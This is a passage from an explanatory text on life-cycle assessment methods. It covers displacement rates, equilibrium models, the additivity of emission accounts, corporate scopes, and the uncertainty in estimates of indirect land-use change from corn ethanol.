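But the competitor may not reduce its output by the full 60 tonnes. More Y on the market lowers the price, so some of the added Y goes to people who would otherwise have bought neither product. If the two goods are interchangeable, the competitor cuts its output by s/(s + d) tonnes for each added tonne of Y. With s = 0.5 and d = 1, the displacement rate is one-third. The plant displaces only 20 tonnes of the competitor's output, which reduces the credit to 10 tonnes of emissions and leaves X with 90. If using the additional goods also causes emissions, those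 belong in the account too. An attributional analyst would have assigned X 40 tonnes by mass or 80 by revenue, regardless of any change in the competitor's output.

The calculation is different for a buyer of Y, because the plant's output depends on demand for X and an extra order for Y cannot increase it. The order leaves less Y for other buyers, and the competing producer makes up some or all of the shortfall. A consequential account of Y therefore includes the competitor's additional emissions and none of the plant's.

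Zink, Geyer and Startz, in *Toward Estimating Displaced Primary Production from Recycling*, write the general relationship for recycling as an equation:

net burden = burden of recycling − (displacement rate × burden of the material displaced)

If recycling displaces several materials, each has its own displacement rate. A rate can exceed one, when recycling prevents more production than it adds, and it can be negative, when recycling increases production of the material it was meant to displace. Zink and colleagues criticise many assessments for assuming a rate of one, often without saying so. They recommend that studies of waste treatment report the break-even rate, below which recycling does more harm than good. In a hypothetical example, recycling a tonne of metal emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide and making a tonne from ore emits 10, so the break-even rate is 0.1.

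### Partial and general equilibrium models

An analyst often has to track more than one price to estimate a displacement rate. When recycled aluminium becomes cheaper, some buyers switch to it from primary aluminium, and the price of primary aluminium falls too. An equilibrium model finds the prices at which supply matches demand in all the markets it covers. The analyst solves the model with and without the change she is studying and compares the outputs.

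A partial equilibrium model covers one market or a few related ones and treats the rest of the economy as given. Zink and colleagues built such a model for aluminium in the United States. Its four main equations describe the supply of and demand for primary and recycled metal, and the demand for each depends on both prices. They estimated the elasticities from annual data for 1971 to 2013. Because price and quantity influence each other, a simple regression of one on the other would mix up the behaviour of buyers and suppliers. To separate the two behaviours, they used a standard statistical method based on factors, such as wages, that affect one side of the market directly and the other only through the price.

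They then raised the supply of recycled aluminium by 5 per cent from 1995 onwards. In the median result, each additional tonne displaced only 0.12 tonnes of primary aluminium at first and 0.07 tonnes after 15 years. These estimates were very uncertain. The middle 90 per cent of simulated rates initially spanned 1.2 tonnes, and some rates were negative, but fewer than 5 per cent of the simulations reached full displacement. When the increase came instead from buyers demanding more recycled metal, primary production usually rose too, and 87 per cent of the estimated displacement rates were negative.

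These estimates are hard to reconcile with the 2019 view that more scrap mainly reduces the production of new metal. This may be because the model treats imports and exports as fixed. Aluminium trades worldwide, so more recycling in America may close a smelter in another country, which the model does not cover. Recycled aluminium may also displace steel, copper or plastic, an effect Zink and colleagues did not estimate. They call their results preliminary, and the 12 per cent figure is certainly unsuitable for other assessments, but their evidence makes the usual assumption of 100 per cent displacement look unsafe for the American market.

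A general equilibrium model covers every industry in an economy and the households that earn and spend wages. It can represent effects that a partial model leaves out. If cheap metal lowers the price of cars, for example, households have more money to spend on flights. The model can also show a growing industry drawing workers and capital away from others. General models lose detail because they usually start from input-output tables, which may combine recycled and primary aluminium into a single sector for metals. They also require elasticities for every sector, many of which nobody has measured well. A model of a single market would miss too many of the effects of a national biofuel mandate, which can change food and fuel prices in many countries, but a general model would add little except uncertainty to an assessment of one chair's redesign. Analysts have used both kinds of model to estimate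 how much land biofuels take up, and their results differ widely.

Both kinds usually assume that buyers and suppliers respond rationally to prices. Koide, Larrea-Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *What can life cycle assessment modeling gain from agent-based modeling?*, suggest instead simulating individual households and companies that can follow habits or copy their neighbours. This requires different data and ways of checking the model. Because a complete causal model is very hard to build, they also think it more useful to place inventory models on a spectrum, by how many causes and effects each includes, than to sort them into two types.

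### Why a difference between footprints can mislead

A much quicker method is to subtract one attributional footprint from another and present the difference as the emissions that a switch would save. Analysts routinely do this with biofuels, reporting the percentage difference between a biofuel's footprint and gasoline's as the change in emissions that the biofuel would cause. *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits* (Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig, 2013) objects that attributional footprints contain too many simplifications to predict real effects on the climate. The article drew several published replies.

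An equation with four terms shows what the subtraction leaves out. Compare a world in which somebody supplies an additional megajoule of ethanol with the same world without it, and divide the emissions of each world into two systems:

- E is the life cycle of the ethanol, in the world that has it.
- R₁ is everything else in that world.
- G is the life cycle of the megajoule of gasoline that the ethanol is supposed to replace, in the world without the ethanol.
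- R₀ is everything else in the world without the ethanol.

change in emissions = (E + R₁) − (G + R₀) = (E − G) + (R₁ − R₀)

The difference between the two footprints is an estimate of E − G. It equals the real change under three assumptions:

1. A megajoule of ethanol displaces exactly one megajoule of gasoline.
2. The footprints, which rest on averages and allocation rules, equal the emissions that appear when somebody makes more ethanol and disappear when somebody makes less gasoline.
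3. Nothing else changes, including crop prices and the use of land.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ethanol has a footprint of 60 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule and the gasoline 90. Each megajoule of ethanol would save 30 grams if it displaced a full megajoule of gasoline. But suppose the additional fuel lowers fuel prices, so that people drive more and the displacement rate is only 0.6. Then 0.4 megajoules of the gasoline stay in use. They are part of R₁ and emit 36 grams, so emissions rise by −30 + 36 = 6 grams, even if both footprints are correct.

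The break-even displacement rate here is 60/90, or two-thirds. If the two fuels are interchangeable, s = 1 and d = 0.5 give this rate, so the ethanol would not change emissions. With s = 0.5 and d = 1, it would add 30 grams per megajoule, as much as it appeared to save based on the footprints. This calculation drops only the first assumption. Additional ethanol may also raise crop prices and lead farmers elsewhere to clear land.

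Plevin and colleagues consider consequential assessment better in principle, but they do not expect it to produce a definitive number either, because its results depend on the scenario. They think it can still help policy-makers find options that do well under a range of assumptions. The invented ethanol would fail that test unless there were good evidence that its displacement rate was above two-thirds.

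## When separate accounts add up to the total

An account is additive if its separate results add up to the total burden. Additivity is a common argument for attributional accounts over consequential ones. The argument is largely right, but attributional accounts are additive only under conditions that most published studies do not meet.

### Two meanings of adding up

Tillman (2000), in *Significance of decision-making for LCA methodology*, described two ways in which the results of life-cycle studies should add up. An analyst with one study of a waste-water system and another of a detergent should be able to add the results to get the burdens of both together. The results for all the products in the world should also add up to the world's total environmental impact.

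The results of separate consequential studies can usually be added together. Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019), in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, point out that if one study estimates the effect of treating more waste water and another the effect of using more detergent, their sum estimates the effect of doing both. This fails only if one decision changes the effect of the other. Suppose a grid's dams have just enough spare water to run one more electric heater, and gas plants supply anything beyond that. Two households each commission a study of buying a heater, and each study finds that emissions will not rise. If both households buy, one heater runs on gas and emissions rise. Doing the studies in sequence avoids the error, provided the second assumes the first heater is already in use. Brander and colleagues think such interactions may be rare, which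 is reasonable for detergent but less so for two national energy policies.

Consequential accounts do fail Tillman's other test, the sum over everything.

### A market of 45 units

Brander and colleagues imagine a market with four products that do the same job. The products enter production in a fixed order, like power stations on a grid, and each has a limited capacity.

| Product | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg CO2e) | Emissions (kg CO2e) |
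|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 45 | | 315 |

If buyers count the average of 7 kilograms for each unit, the 45 units add up to the 315 kilograms that the market emits. The total is also right if the analyst traces each unit to its maker, so that buyers count 5 kilograms for each unit from A and 10 for each unit from D.

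In a consequential account, a unit's footprint is the emissions that one more unit would add. The makers of A, B and C already produce all they can, so the extra unit has to come from D, which adds 10 kilograms. This holds even for a customer who insists on A, because she takes a unit that somebody else would have bought, and in the end somebody buys one from D instead. Each of the 45 units therefore has a consequential footprint of 10 kilograms, and the footprints sum to 450 kilograms, which is 135 more than the market emits.

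The figure of 10 is correct for each buyer separately, because any one of them who gave up her unit would cut emissions by 10 kilograms. But they could not all save that much. Once ten buyers had left, nobody would make D, and the next to leave would save only 6 kilograms.

The footprints can also sum to less than the market's emissions. If demand were only 30 units, C would be the marginal product and the footprints would sum to 30 × 6 = 180 kilograms, while the market would emit 185.

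The general reason is simple. Write B(Q) for the total burden at output Q, and B′(Q) for the burden that one more unit adds. The consequential footprints then sum to Q × B′(Q). This equals B(Q) at every level of output only if B(Q) = cQ for some constant c, which means that the total burden is proportional to output. (At one particular level the two can coincide by luck, if the marginal unit happens to emit as much as the average one.)

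Burdens are not proportional to output when suppliers differ, as they do in this market, or when part of the burden is fixed. A bus carrying 30 passengers might emit 30 kilograms on its route, and only 0.1 kilograms less for each passenger who stayed home. The passengers' consequential footprints would then add up to only 3 of the 30 kilograms.

A linear model does not solve the problem. If an analyst fills the technology matrix with marginal data, the results will be additive, but their sum will be the 450 kilograms that would be emitted if D supplied everybody.

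### Taking away one party at a time

The same difficulty arises with companies and countries. An obvious way to measure one party's contribution is to subtract the total without it from the total with it. These contributions sum to the total if each party adds the same amount whether or not the others are there, but often the amount depends on the others.

When parties replace one another, their contributions sum to less than the total. In the GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?*, ten people throw rocks at a window at the same moment and it breaks. If any one of the rocks would have been enough, the window would still have broken with one fewer thrower. Each thrower therefore contributes nothing, and the ten contributions sum to zero even though the window broke.

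When a supplier leaves a market, its competitors usually replace only part of its output. Suppose 100 small suppliers each emit a tonne, and if any one withdraws, the others replace two-thirds of its output. If they emit as much per unit as it did, its withdrawal cuts total emissions by a third of a tonne. Adding up this figure for all 100 suppliers gives about 33 tonnes, out of the 100 they emit. If all the suppliers withdrew together, nobody would be left to replace them, and emissions would fall by the full 100 tonnes.

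When parties reinforce one another, their contributions sum to more than the total. One example is smog, which Schaubroeck and colleagues discuss for another reason. It forms when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds react in the air. Suppose traffic is a town's only source of nitrogen oxides and a paint factory is its only source of the organic compounds. Removing either one would prevent all the smog, so each contributes the full amount, and their contributions sum to twice the smog in the air.

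Reinforcement can be weaker than that. To show why they want attributional models to be linear, Schaubroeck and colleagues consider an impact that grows with the square of the number of apples. Five apples have an impact of 25 and two apples an impact of 4, but seven apples have an impact of 49. If one person buys five and another buys two, removing the first purchase lowers the impact by 45 and removing the second lowers it by 24, so their contributions sum to 69, more than the total of 49.

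An analyst can make the contributions add up to the total by removing the parties one at a time and measuring the effect of each removal, but the results depend on the order. The first nine rock-throwers removed contribute nothing, and the last is assigned the whole window. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over every possible order, which would assign each thrower a tenth of the window. That seems fair, but the tenth is set by a rule and doesn't measure what would have happened if one of the ten had stayed at home.

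### The 100 per cent rule

Attributional accounts avoid these problems because they divide an existing total. LCA practitioners sometimes call Tillman's claim about all the world's products the 100 per cent rule. Finnveden and colleagues rejected this rule in the dispute over substitution credits, and they give a simple counterexample in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*.

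Suppose that making and burning the diesel for a town's waste truck emits 100 tonnes a year. A study of the diesel counts those 100 tonnes. So does a study of the truck, because it has to include the fuel, and so does a study of the town's waste system. All three can be good attributional studies, but adding them together would put the diesel's emissions at 300 tonnes.

The refinery is another source of error. It makes 10 to 15 products besides diesel, and analysts may use different allocation rules for them. The sum can then be too high, as it was for the plant whose buyers counted 140 tonnes out of 100. If the rules were swapped, the sum would be too low.

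Finnveden and colleagues accept that the rule could hold in principle if everybody agreed on which products to include, where to draw the system boundaries, which allocation method to use and how to treat long-lived products. The usual choice is to include only final products, which people consume directly and are not part of another product's life cycle. In the example, the only final product is the collection of the town's waste, so the 100 tonnes are counted once.

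In the earlier economy with only a power station and a refinery, an order for 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity led to 120 kilograms of carbon dioxide, 20 of them from the refinery. If households buy nothing else, the order's inventory equals the two plants' total emissions. Adding a separate account for the 200 litres of fuel would raise the sum to 140 kilograms, because it would count the refinery's 20 kilograms twice.

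The boundaries have to be complete as well as consistent. If every analyst stops tracing the supply chain before the insurer's lifts, nobody counts the steel in them, and the sum is too low. Timing also matters for durable goods such as an apartment block, which may cause large emissions in the year it is built and then house people for 80 years. Without a rule for spreading the construction emissions over those decades, the tenants' footprints will add up to the emissions of any given year only by accident. Weidema and others have objected that additivity requires the unrealistic assumption that all of a product's impacts happen at the same time. Schaubroeck and colleagues disagree, because an analyst can also add up burdens that are spread over time.

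The diesel example refutes Tillman's version of the rule, which covers all products. It does not refute the 2011 UNEP and SETAC definition, which requires only that the accounts of all final products sum to the world's observed burdens. But it does make that requirement seem rather remote from practice, because most LCAs are not of final products and it is hard to say which products are final. The diesel in a family's car can seem final because the family buys and uses it, but it is also part of the car's life cycle.

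The conditions are easier to meet for a single company than for the whole world. A company knows what it sells, and it can set its boundaries and allocation rules so that its products' footprints add up to its total. Finnveden and colleagues call this a special case.

Schaubroeck and colleagues found that additivity can also fail when emissions are converted into impacts. If one product's life cycle emits the nitrogen oxides and another's emits the organic compounds that together form smog, a strictly additive account would have to divide the smog between them. In practice, analysts instead estimate the effect of each pollutant with the other at its usual background level. The separate smog estimates then don't add up to the total, even if the tonnes of each pollutant do. Carbon footprints avoid this problem because they use a fixed factor for each gas.

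### Several parties, one emission

*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) describes a problem that arose when companies began to calculate their own ecological footprints, which analysts had mostly calculated for whole populations. A population's footprint already included the supply chains of everything it bought, so adding the companies' footprints counted those supply chains again, and the sum exceeded the national total. The committee drafting standards for the method faced a dilemma. If producers and consumers both have accounts and nobody may count anything twice, those accounts can't all cover the full life cycle.

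Corporate greenhouse gas reports allow double-counting but sort emissions into three scopes. A company's scope 1 emissions come from facilities it controls. Its scope 2 emissions come from generating the energy it buys, such as electricity. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those from its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of what it sells. Suppose a power station emits 100 tonnes to supply an aluminium smelter, which sells all its metal to a carmaker. The 100 tonnes are scope 1 for the power station, scope 2 for the smelter and scope 3 for the carmaker. All three companies report them, so adding up only scope 1 emissions gives the total without double-counting.

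Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018) argued in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that responsibility is not a conserved quantity like mass, so several parties can each take full responsibility for the same harm. Brander and colleagues use the scopes to reply that separate accounts can still add up to the total, as long as one set of figures does not overlap. Companies' scope 1 emissions leave out what households emit from their own boilers and cars, so a complete total needs those too. The GHG Management Institute compares scope 3 to a version of the broken window in which ten more people gathered the rocks for the ten throwers, and all twenty are to blame on the reasoning behind scope 3.

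Lenzen and colleagues prefer to divide each emission among the parties so that no tonne is counted twice. *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* describes a division in which the shares get smaller with distance from where the damage occurs. If each company kept half of what reached it and passed the rest on to its customer, the power station would keep 50 of its 100 tonnes, the smelter 25 and the carmaker 12.5, and the car buyers would take the last 12.5.

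Shares of emissions can add up to the total and still be arbitrary. Lenzen and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for this reason. In their example, three companies in a supply chain emit 50, 30 and 20 units. The scheme takes each company's running total of emissions up to its own stage (50, 80 and 100) and scales these down to sum to 100, which gives shares of about 22, 35 and 43. If the third company then sells through an agent who emits nothing and adds no value, the running totals become 50, 80, 100 and 100, and the shares become about 15, 24, 30 and 30. The shares still sum to the total, but adding an agent at the far end of the chain has cut the first company's share by almost a third.

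Additivity also does not settle which party should bear the burden. Marques, Rodrigues and colleagues (2012), in *Income-based environmental responsibility*, calculated the carbon dioxide emissions of 112 regions in 2004 in three ways. The producer account assigns emissions to the region where they occur, and the consumer account assigns them to the region that consumes the final goods. The income account follows the supply chain in the opposite direction from the consumer account and assigns each region the emissions that its wages, profits and rents depend on. A country that lives by selling oil is therefore assigned some of the emissions its customers produce by burning it.

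| Emissions in 2004 (million tonnes CO2) | Producer | Consumer | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,071 | 3,147 | 3,451 |
| United States | 4,879 | 5,512 | 4,650 |
| Norway | 52 | 47 | 143 |
| Switzerland | 27 | 72 | 60 |
| All 112 regions | 21,731 | 21,731 | 21,731 |

Each account sums to the same total, so the total is no reason to prefer one over another. But Norway's emissions triple when they are counted by income instead of consumption, and Switzerland's nearly triple when they are counted by consumption instead of production.

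The sum is right only if every country uses the same accounting method. Lenzen and colleagues mention that Denmark's official inventory once included a correction for trade in electricity. In dry years, Denmark burned coal to export power to Norway and Sweden, which normally rely more on hydropower. If Denmark subtracted the emissions from those exports while its neighbours reported only emissions within their own borders, no country would count them.

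### Dividing a fixed budget

Additivity matters most when there is a limit to divide. Suppose a regulator wants the market of 45 units to emit no more than 270 kilograms and allows each buyer 6. Each buyer is 1 kilogram over by the average account, which adds up to the true excess of 45. By the consequential account, each is 4 kilograms over, for an apparent excess of 180.

An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the regulator limits the 100 small suppliers to 50 tonnes in total, or half a tonne each. If any one of them withdrew, emissions would fall by only a third of a tonne, so every supplier complies by that measure. But together they emit 100 tonnes, twice the limit. A limit on the combined risk from AI developers could fail in the same way.

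Brander and colleagues argue that this is why science-based targets need attributional accounts. The Science Based Targets initiative tries to align companies' emission targets with a global carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping warming below a given level. In its sectoral method, analysts estimate each sector's future output and share of the budget, then use these to set a limit on each company's emissions per unit of output. For warming of 2°C, Brander and colleagues cite a budget of 550 to 1,300 billion tonnes between 2011 and 2050. If all companies meet their targets, their emissions should in theory sum to no more than the budget. This also depends on the output forecasts, since a company can meet a target per tonne of steel and still emit too much by making more steel than forecast.

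Absolute environmental sustainability assessment applies the same idea to countries, industries and products, and to other environmental limits besides the climate. de Bantel, Pirson and colleagues (2026), in *UNCASExt*, give its central formula, which an analyst works out separately for each kind of damage:

sustainability ratio = burden of the activity / (allocated share × carrying capacity)

The carrying capacity is the largest burden that natural systems can sustain without changes that are irreversible or hard to repair. If it is 1,000 units and an industry's share is 2 per cent, the industry is allowed 20 units. If it causes 30, the ratio of its burden to its allowance is 1.5. An activity counts as sustainable if this ratio is no higher than 1 for every kind of damage.

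Natural science can help set the carrying capacity, but the shares depend on a view of what is fair. Analysts may divide the capacity equally per person, in proportion to past emissions, by economic output or according to need. De Bantel and colleagues report that this choice has affected the results more than any other source of uncertainty.

Everyone also has to use the same rule to divide the carrying capacity. Marques and colleagues list population and income figures for 2004, which give China about 20 per cent of the world's people and 4 per cent of its output, and the United States about 5 per cent of the people and 28 per cent of the output. Together, the two countries would get 25 per cent of the carrying capacity if it were divided by population and 33 per cent if it were divided by output. If China used population and the United States used output, they would claim 49 per cent.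 If every country chose the rule that suited it best, the shares would sum to more than 100 per cent, and every country could stay within its share while the world exceeded its limit.

The burden and the share also have to cover the same activities. Many studies measure the burden with a life-cycle assessment, which includes the industry's suppliers, but base the share only on the value that the industry itself adds, which makes the allowance too small. de Bantel and colleagues compared matched and mismatched shares across the industries and regions of a large input-output database, and found that mismatches could make the allowance too small by a median factor of 4.6. At that factor, an industry whose burden is actually half its allowance would appear to exceed the allowance more than twofold.

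When accounts overlap, as those of a smelter and the carmaker it supplies do, their shares of the carrying capacity must overlap too. The carmaker's burden includes the smelter's emissions, so its share must include room for them. The shares can therefore legitimately sum to more than 100 per cent. De Bantel and colleagues add that they must still sum to exactly 100 per cent once the analyst removes the overlaps, just as shares based on scope 1 emissions alone must.

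### The Rodrigues conditions

In 2006, João Rodrigues and colleagues listed properties that a measure of environmental responsibility should have. One was that the responsibilities of all agents should sum to the total environmental pressure. Another was that an agent's responsibility should fall only if total pressure fell.

They also wanted the measure to include indirect effects and to treat consumption and production alike. They arrived at the average of an agent's consumer account and its income account. For China in 2004, this would be 3,299 million tonnes, based on figures from Marques and colleagues. Lenzen and colleagues rejected the equal treatment, partly because companies in a supply chain differ greatly in how freely they can choose their suppliers and customers, but claimed that their own shared measure had all the other properties.

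Weidema and colleagues reply that no single measure can meet both the condition on the sum and the condition on signals. They argue that a sum of responsibilities describes the world in a fixed state, and that an analyst cannot study a change, such as a fall in pressure, in a system she holds fixed. Suppose a buyer in the market of 45 units switches from D to A. If her account follows the product she buys, it falls from 10 kilograms to 5. The buyer who has to take D instead goes from 5 to 10, so the accounts still sum to 315. But the first buyer's responsibility has fallen although the market emits as much as before, which is the kind of signal Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to rule out. Consequential accounts would give her no credit for the switch, but they would sum to 450 rather than 315. Brander and colleagues agree that one measure cannot meet both conditions, and propose keeping an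 attributional account for the sum and a consequential one for decisions.

Taken literally, though, the two conditions are compatible. A regulator could assign each of the 45 buyers a forty-fifth of the market's emissions. The accounts would always sum to the total, and no buyer's account could fall unless the total fell. But this measure would give buyers almost no incentive to cut emissions. If a buyer gave up her unit, she would save 10 kilograms, but her own account would fall by only about 0.2 kilograms, the same amount as if another buyer had given up a unit instead.

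Requiring separate accounts to add up to the total can conflict with the stronger demand that each party answer for the full difference it makes. For two parties, those differences add up to the total only if each would add the same amount without the other. Suppliers that replace one another do not meet that condition, and neither do the traffic and the paint factory.

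## Biofuels and the disagreement among land-use models

When an American farmer sells corn to an ethanol plant instead of a cattle farm, less corn is left for feed. Its price rises, and other farmers replace part of the missing corn, some of them by ploughing up forest or grassland. This is called indirect land-use change because it happens through crop prices, away from the fields that grow the fuel crop. Like the soy fields in the whisky example, the cleared land belongs in a consequential account but normally not in an attributional one. For corn ethanol, estimates of the emissions from this land conversion range from under 4 to 104 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule of fuel. Gasoline's entire footprint is about 92 grams, so the choice of estimate can determine whether ethanol appears to help the climate at all.

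### From fuel demand to cleared land

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which regulates the carbon intensity of the state's fuels, explains in its *Detailed Analysis for Indirect Land Use Change* how demand for ethanol affects crop prices. More demand for ethanol raises the price of corn, so farmers plant corn on fields that used to grow soybeans or wheat, which makes those crops scarcer and more expensive too.

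Higher crop prices then lead people and livestock to consume less, and lead farmers to grow more on existing land (with fertiliser, for example, or a second harvest each year) and to bring new land into cultivation. Together these three responses have to make up for the crops that went into fuel, minus the crops that the ethanol plant's by-product replaces as animal feed. Only the new land causes a large release of carbon. Burning the vegetation releases its carbon at once, the disturbed soil loses carbon over the following years, and a cleared forest no longer absorbs carbon.

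The new cropland can be on another continent and grow a different crop. Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change* gives the example of American refiners making fuel from soybean oil that would otherwise be exported. Vegetable oil prices rise worldwide, and growers in Southeast Asia may plant more oil palms to supply the food market. *US biofuel production and policy* (Taheripour and Tyner, 2020) likewise attributes the link between American biofuels and land use in Malaysia and Indonesia to buyers switching between vegetable oils.

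Nobody can observe the whole chain of causes from ethanol production to cleared land. A Brazilian farmer who clears a field because soybean prices are high cannot know how much of the price is due to ethanol and how much to Chinese demand for meat. National statistics don't separate the causes either. CARB's model predicts that ethanol reduces American corn exports, yet exports held roughly steady while ethanol production grew rapidly. CARB replies that the model predicts only that exports would have been higher without the ethanol. This is correct, but it means that export figures alone cannot confirm or refute the model.

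### The estimate of 2008

Most earlier studies had found that replacing gasoline with corn ethanol modestly reduces emissions. In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, Searchinger and colleagues (2008) objected that these studies credited ethanol with the carbon that the corn absorbs but ignored how the land would otherwise have been used. They used a worldwide agricultural model to estimate the effects of the United States making 56 billion litres more corn ethanol in 2016 than projected.

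The additional ethanol would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares, though its by-product would replace about a third of the diverted animal feed. In the model, the price of corn rose by 40 per cent, that of soybeans by 20 and that of wheat by 17, and American corn exports fell by 62 per cent. Farmers in other countries replaced most of the lost exports, but generally needed more land per tonne because their yields were lower. In all, farmers brought 10.8 million hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.2 million in the United States.

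To convert hectares into emissions, Searchinger and colleagues assumed that farmers in each region would clear the same mix of forest, savannah and grassland as in the 1990s. Clearing would release all the carbon in the plants and a quarter of the carbon in the soil. With an allowance for the growth of young forests that farmers cut down, this came to an average of 351 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per hectare. The rest is division:

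land-use emissions per megajoule = (hectares converted × emissions per hectare) / (megajoules of fuel per year × years)

The numerator is 10.8 million × 351, or about 3.8 billion tonnes. A litre of ethanol contains roughly 21 megajoules, so 56 billion litres a year for 30 years contain about 36 trillion megajoules. Dividing the emissions by the energy gives around 105 grams per megajoule, close to the article's 104.

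Without land-use change, corn ethanol emitted 74 grams per megajoule, 20 per cent less than gasoline. With it, ethanol emitted 177 grams, nearly twice as much as gasoline. The article also expresses this as a payback period. Each megajoule of annual output starts with a debt of 104 × 30 = 3,120 grams and saves 18 grams a year, so the debt takes about 170 years to repay. (The article gives 167, from unrounded figures.)

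Because their inputs were uncertain, Searchinger and colleagues also tested a far more favourable set. They assumed that higher prices would raise yields enough to supply 20 per cent of the replacement grain, that each converted hectare would emit half as much, and that better technology would put ethanol's emissions 40 per cent below gasoline's before counting emissions from land-use change. The payback period was still 34 years. It is so long because a hectare of corn grown for ethanol saves 1.8 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, while clearing a hectare of forest releases at least 604 tonnes, which would take more than 300 years to offset. Clearing a hectare of grassland or savannah releases at least 75 tonnes, which would take about 42 years to offset.

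But this argument works only if farmers clear a lot of new land, which Searchinger and colleagues partly assumed in their main estimate. They assumed that ethanol would have no net effect on yields, because gains from better irrigation and more fertiliser would cancel losses from using poorer land. They also kept one of the assumptions behind subtracting footprints, that a megajoule of ethanol displaces a full megajoule of gasoline.

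### The inputs that matter most

A land-use model can have hundreds of inputs, many of them elasticities. *Carbon Accounting and Economic Model Uncertainty of Emissions from Biofuels-Induced Land Use* (Plevin, Beckman and colleagues, 2015) used a Monte Carlo simulation to find out which ones matter. For each of three fuels, the simulation calculated emissions 6,000 times, each time drawing a value for nearly every input at random from a plausible range. The economic part was a version of GTAP, a general equilibrium model from Purdue University, that divides the world into 19 regions. A second model converted the hectares of land-use change into emissions.

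For corn ethanol, nearly half of the variation in the results came from one input, the yield response, which is the percentage by which a crop's yield rises when its price rises by 1 per cent. If farmers respond to higher prices mainly by getting more corn from each field, they need little new land.

CARB used another version of the same model, GTAP-BIO, to set its official values. The table shows 15 of CARB's 30 runs for corn ethanol, in grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule. The columns differ in how productive CARB assumed newly cleared land to be.

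| Yield response | New land 20% less productive than baseline | Baseline | New land 20% more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| 0.10 | 28.4 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| 0.175 | 22.4 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| 0.25 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| 0.35 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 11.5 |

(The other 15 runs assume that owners of pasture also respond to prices more strongly, which lowers each figure by one or two grams.)

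Moving down any column more than halves the result, and the evidence for choosing among the values is poor. Purdue's usual value of 0.25 is an average of four older estimates. According to Plevin and colleagues, several of the supporting studies used data on American corn from the 1950s to the 1980s, but the model applied the value to every crop in every region. Steven Berry, a Yale economist whom CARB hired to review the inputs, also criticised the statistics behind it. He estimated 0.03 for American corn and suggested 0.10 for the world. Other economists have found 0.15 for American corn and 0.43 for American wheat.

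CARB's staff concluded that the true response was probably small, but they gave equal weight to all five values in the table, and the 30 runs averaged 19.8 grams. The model can't determine which runs belong in the average, and including only the twelve with a response of 0.05 or 0.10 would have raised it by a third, to 26.3 grams.

Emissions also depend on food consumption, because when higher prices make people eat less, farmers have less to replace. In Searchinger's model, world meat consumption fell by 0.9 per cent, and about half of the effect on diets came from people in developing countries eating worse. Hertel and colleagues' 2010 GTAP estimate rose by 41 per cent when they held food consumption fixed. The lower estimate, which lets consumption fall, is the right one for a consequential account because eating less does reduce emissions. A regulator may still not want to credit a fuel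 for making poor people eat less, but holding food consumption fixed for that reason brings a normative rule into an account that was supposed to describe only consequences.

Trade assumptions determine where farmers replace the crops diverted to fuel. In GTAP, buyers treat the same crop from two countries as imperfect substitutes, so they tend to stay with domestic crops and their usual trading partners. Plevin and colleagues found that making substitution among foreign suppliers easier raised emissions from corn ethanol. American corn yields are the highest in the world, so growing the same amount abroad takes more land. CARB acknowledged that buyers may be less loyal in the long run than they are in the model, and listed the question for later work.

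A model also has to specify which land farmers may convert. GTAP-BIO does not let them convert unmanaged forest, and Plevin and colleagues warned that allowing it could shift the whole range of results substantially. Most of the converted land in CARB's corn runs is "cropland-pasture", marginal land that farmers alternate between crops and grazing. The runs convert between 1.7 and 2.5 million hectares of it worldwide and less than a million hectares of forest. Because they lacked data on emissions from converting cropland-pasture, Plevin and colleagues let the figure vary from zero to the full amount for ordinary pasture.

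Small errors about location can matter a great deal because carbon stocks differ so much. In the extreme case of peat, CARB assumes that a hectare emits 95 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 2,850 tonnes over 30 years, which is eight times Searchinger's average for a converted hectare. CARB assigns 71.4 grams per megajoule to palm biodiesel and 14.5 to canola biodiesel.

Studies spread the emissions from land-use change over a number of years set by convention. American studies usually use 30 years of fuel production, while some European studies use 20, which raises a given estimate by half. Plevin and colleagues call the 30-year period arbitrary and say that spreading the emissions evenly understates the harm, because most of the carbon is released early and stays in the atmosphere.

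### How far apart the estimates are

In the Monte Carlo simulation, corn ethanol caused 25 grams of land-use emissions per megajoule on average, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 13 and 42. Sugarcane ethanol and soybean biodiesel had almost the same average. Across the fuels, the standard deviation was between 20 and 45 per cent of the mean, and no run produced zero or negative emissions.

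Plevin and colleagues compare this with several earlier estimates. Hertel's 2010 study varied a few economic inputs and the emissions per hectare. In an article from the same year, Plevin and others used no economic model of their own, but combined ranges for the carbon released with the land requirements that different economic models had reported. They concluded that the choice of economic model caused most of the uncertainty. Laborde and Valin (2011) studied European policy with another general equilibrium model, MIRAGE. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made an estimate in 2010 for the Renewable Fuel Standard, the federal programme that requires minimum amounts of biofuel in US transport fuel.

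| Corn ethanol | Central estimate (g CO2e/MJ) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | – |
| Plevin and others, 2010 | 62 | 21 to 142 |
| EPA, 2010 (land outside the US only) | 30 | 22 to 40 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 | 2 to 52 |
| Plevin and colleagues, 2015 | 25 | 13 to 42 |
| CARB | 19.8 | 10.6 to 34.3 |
| Laborde and Valin, 2011 | 7 | 4 to 8.8 |

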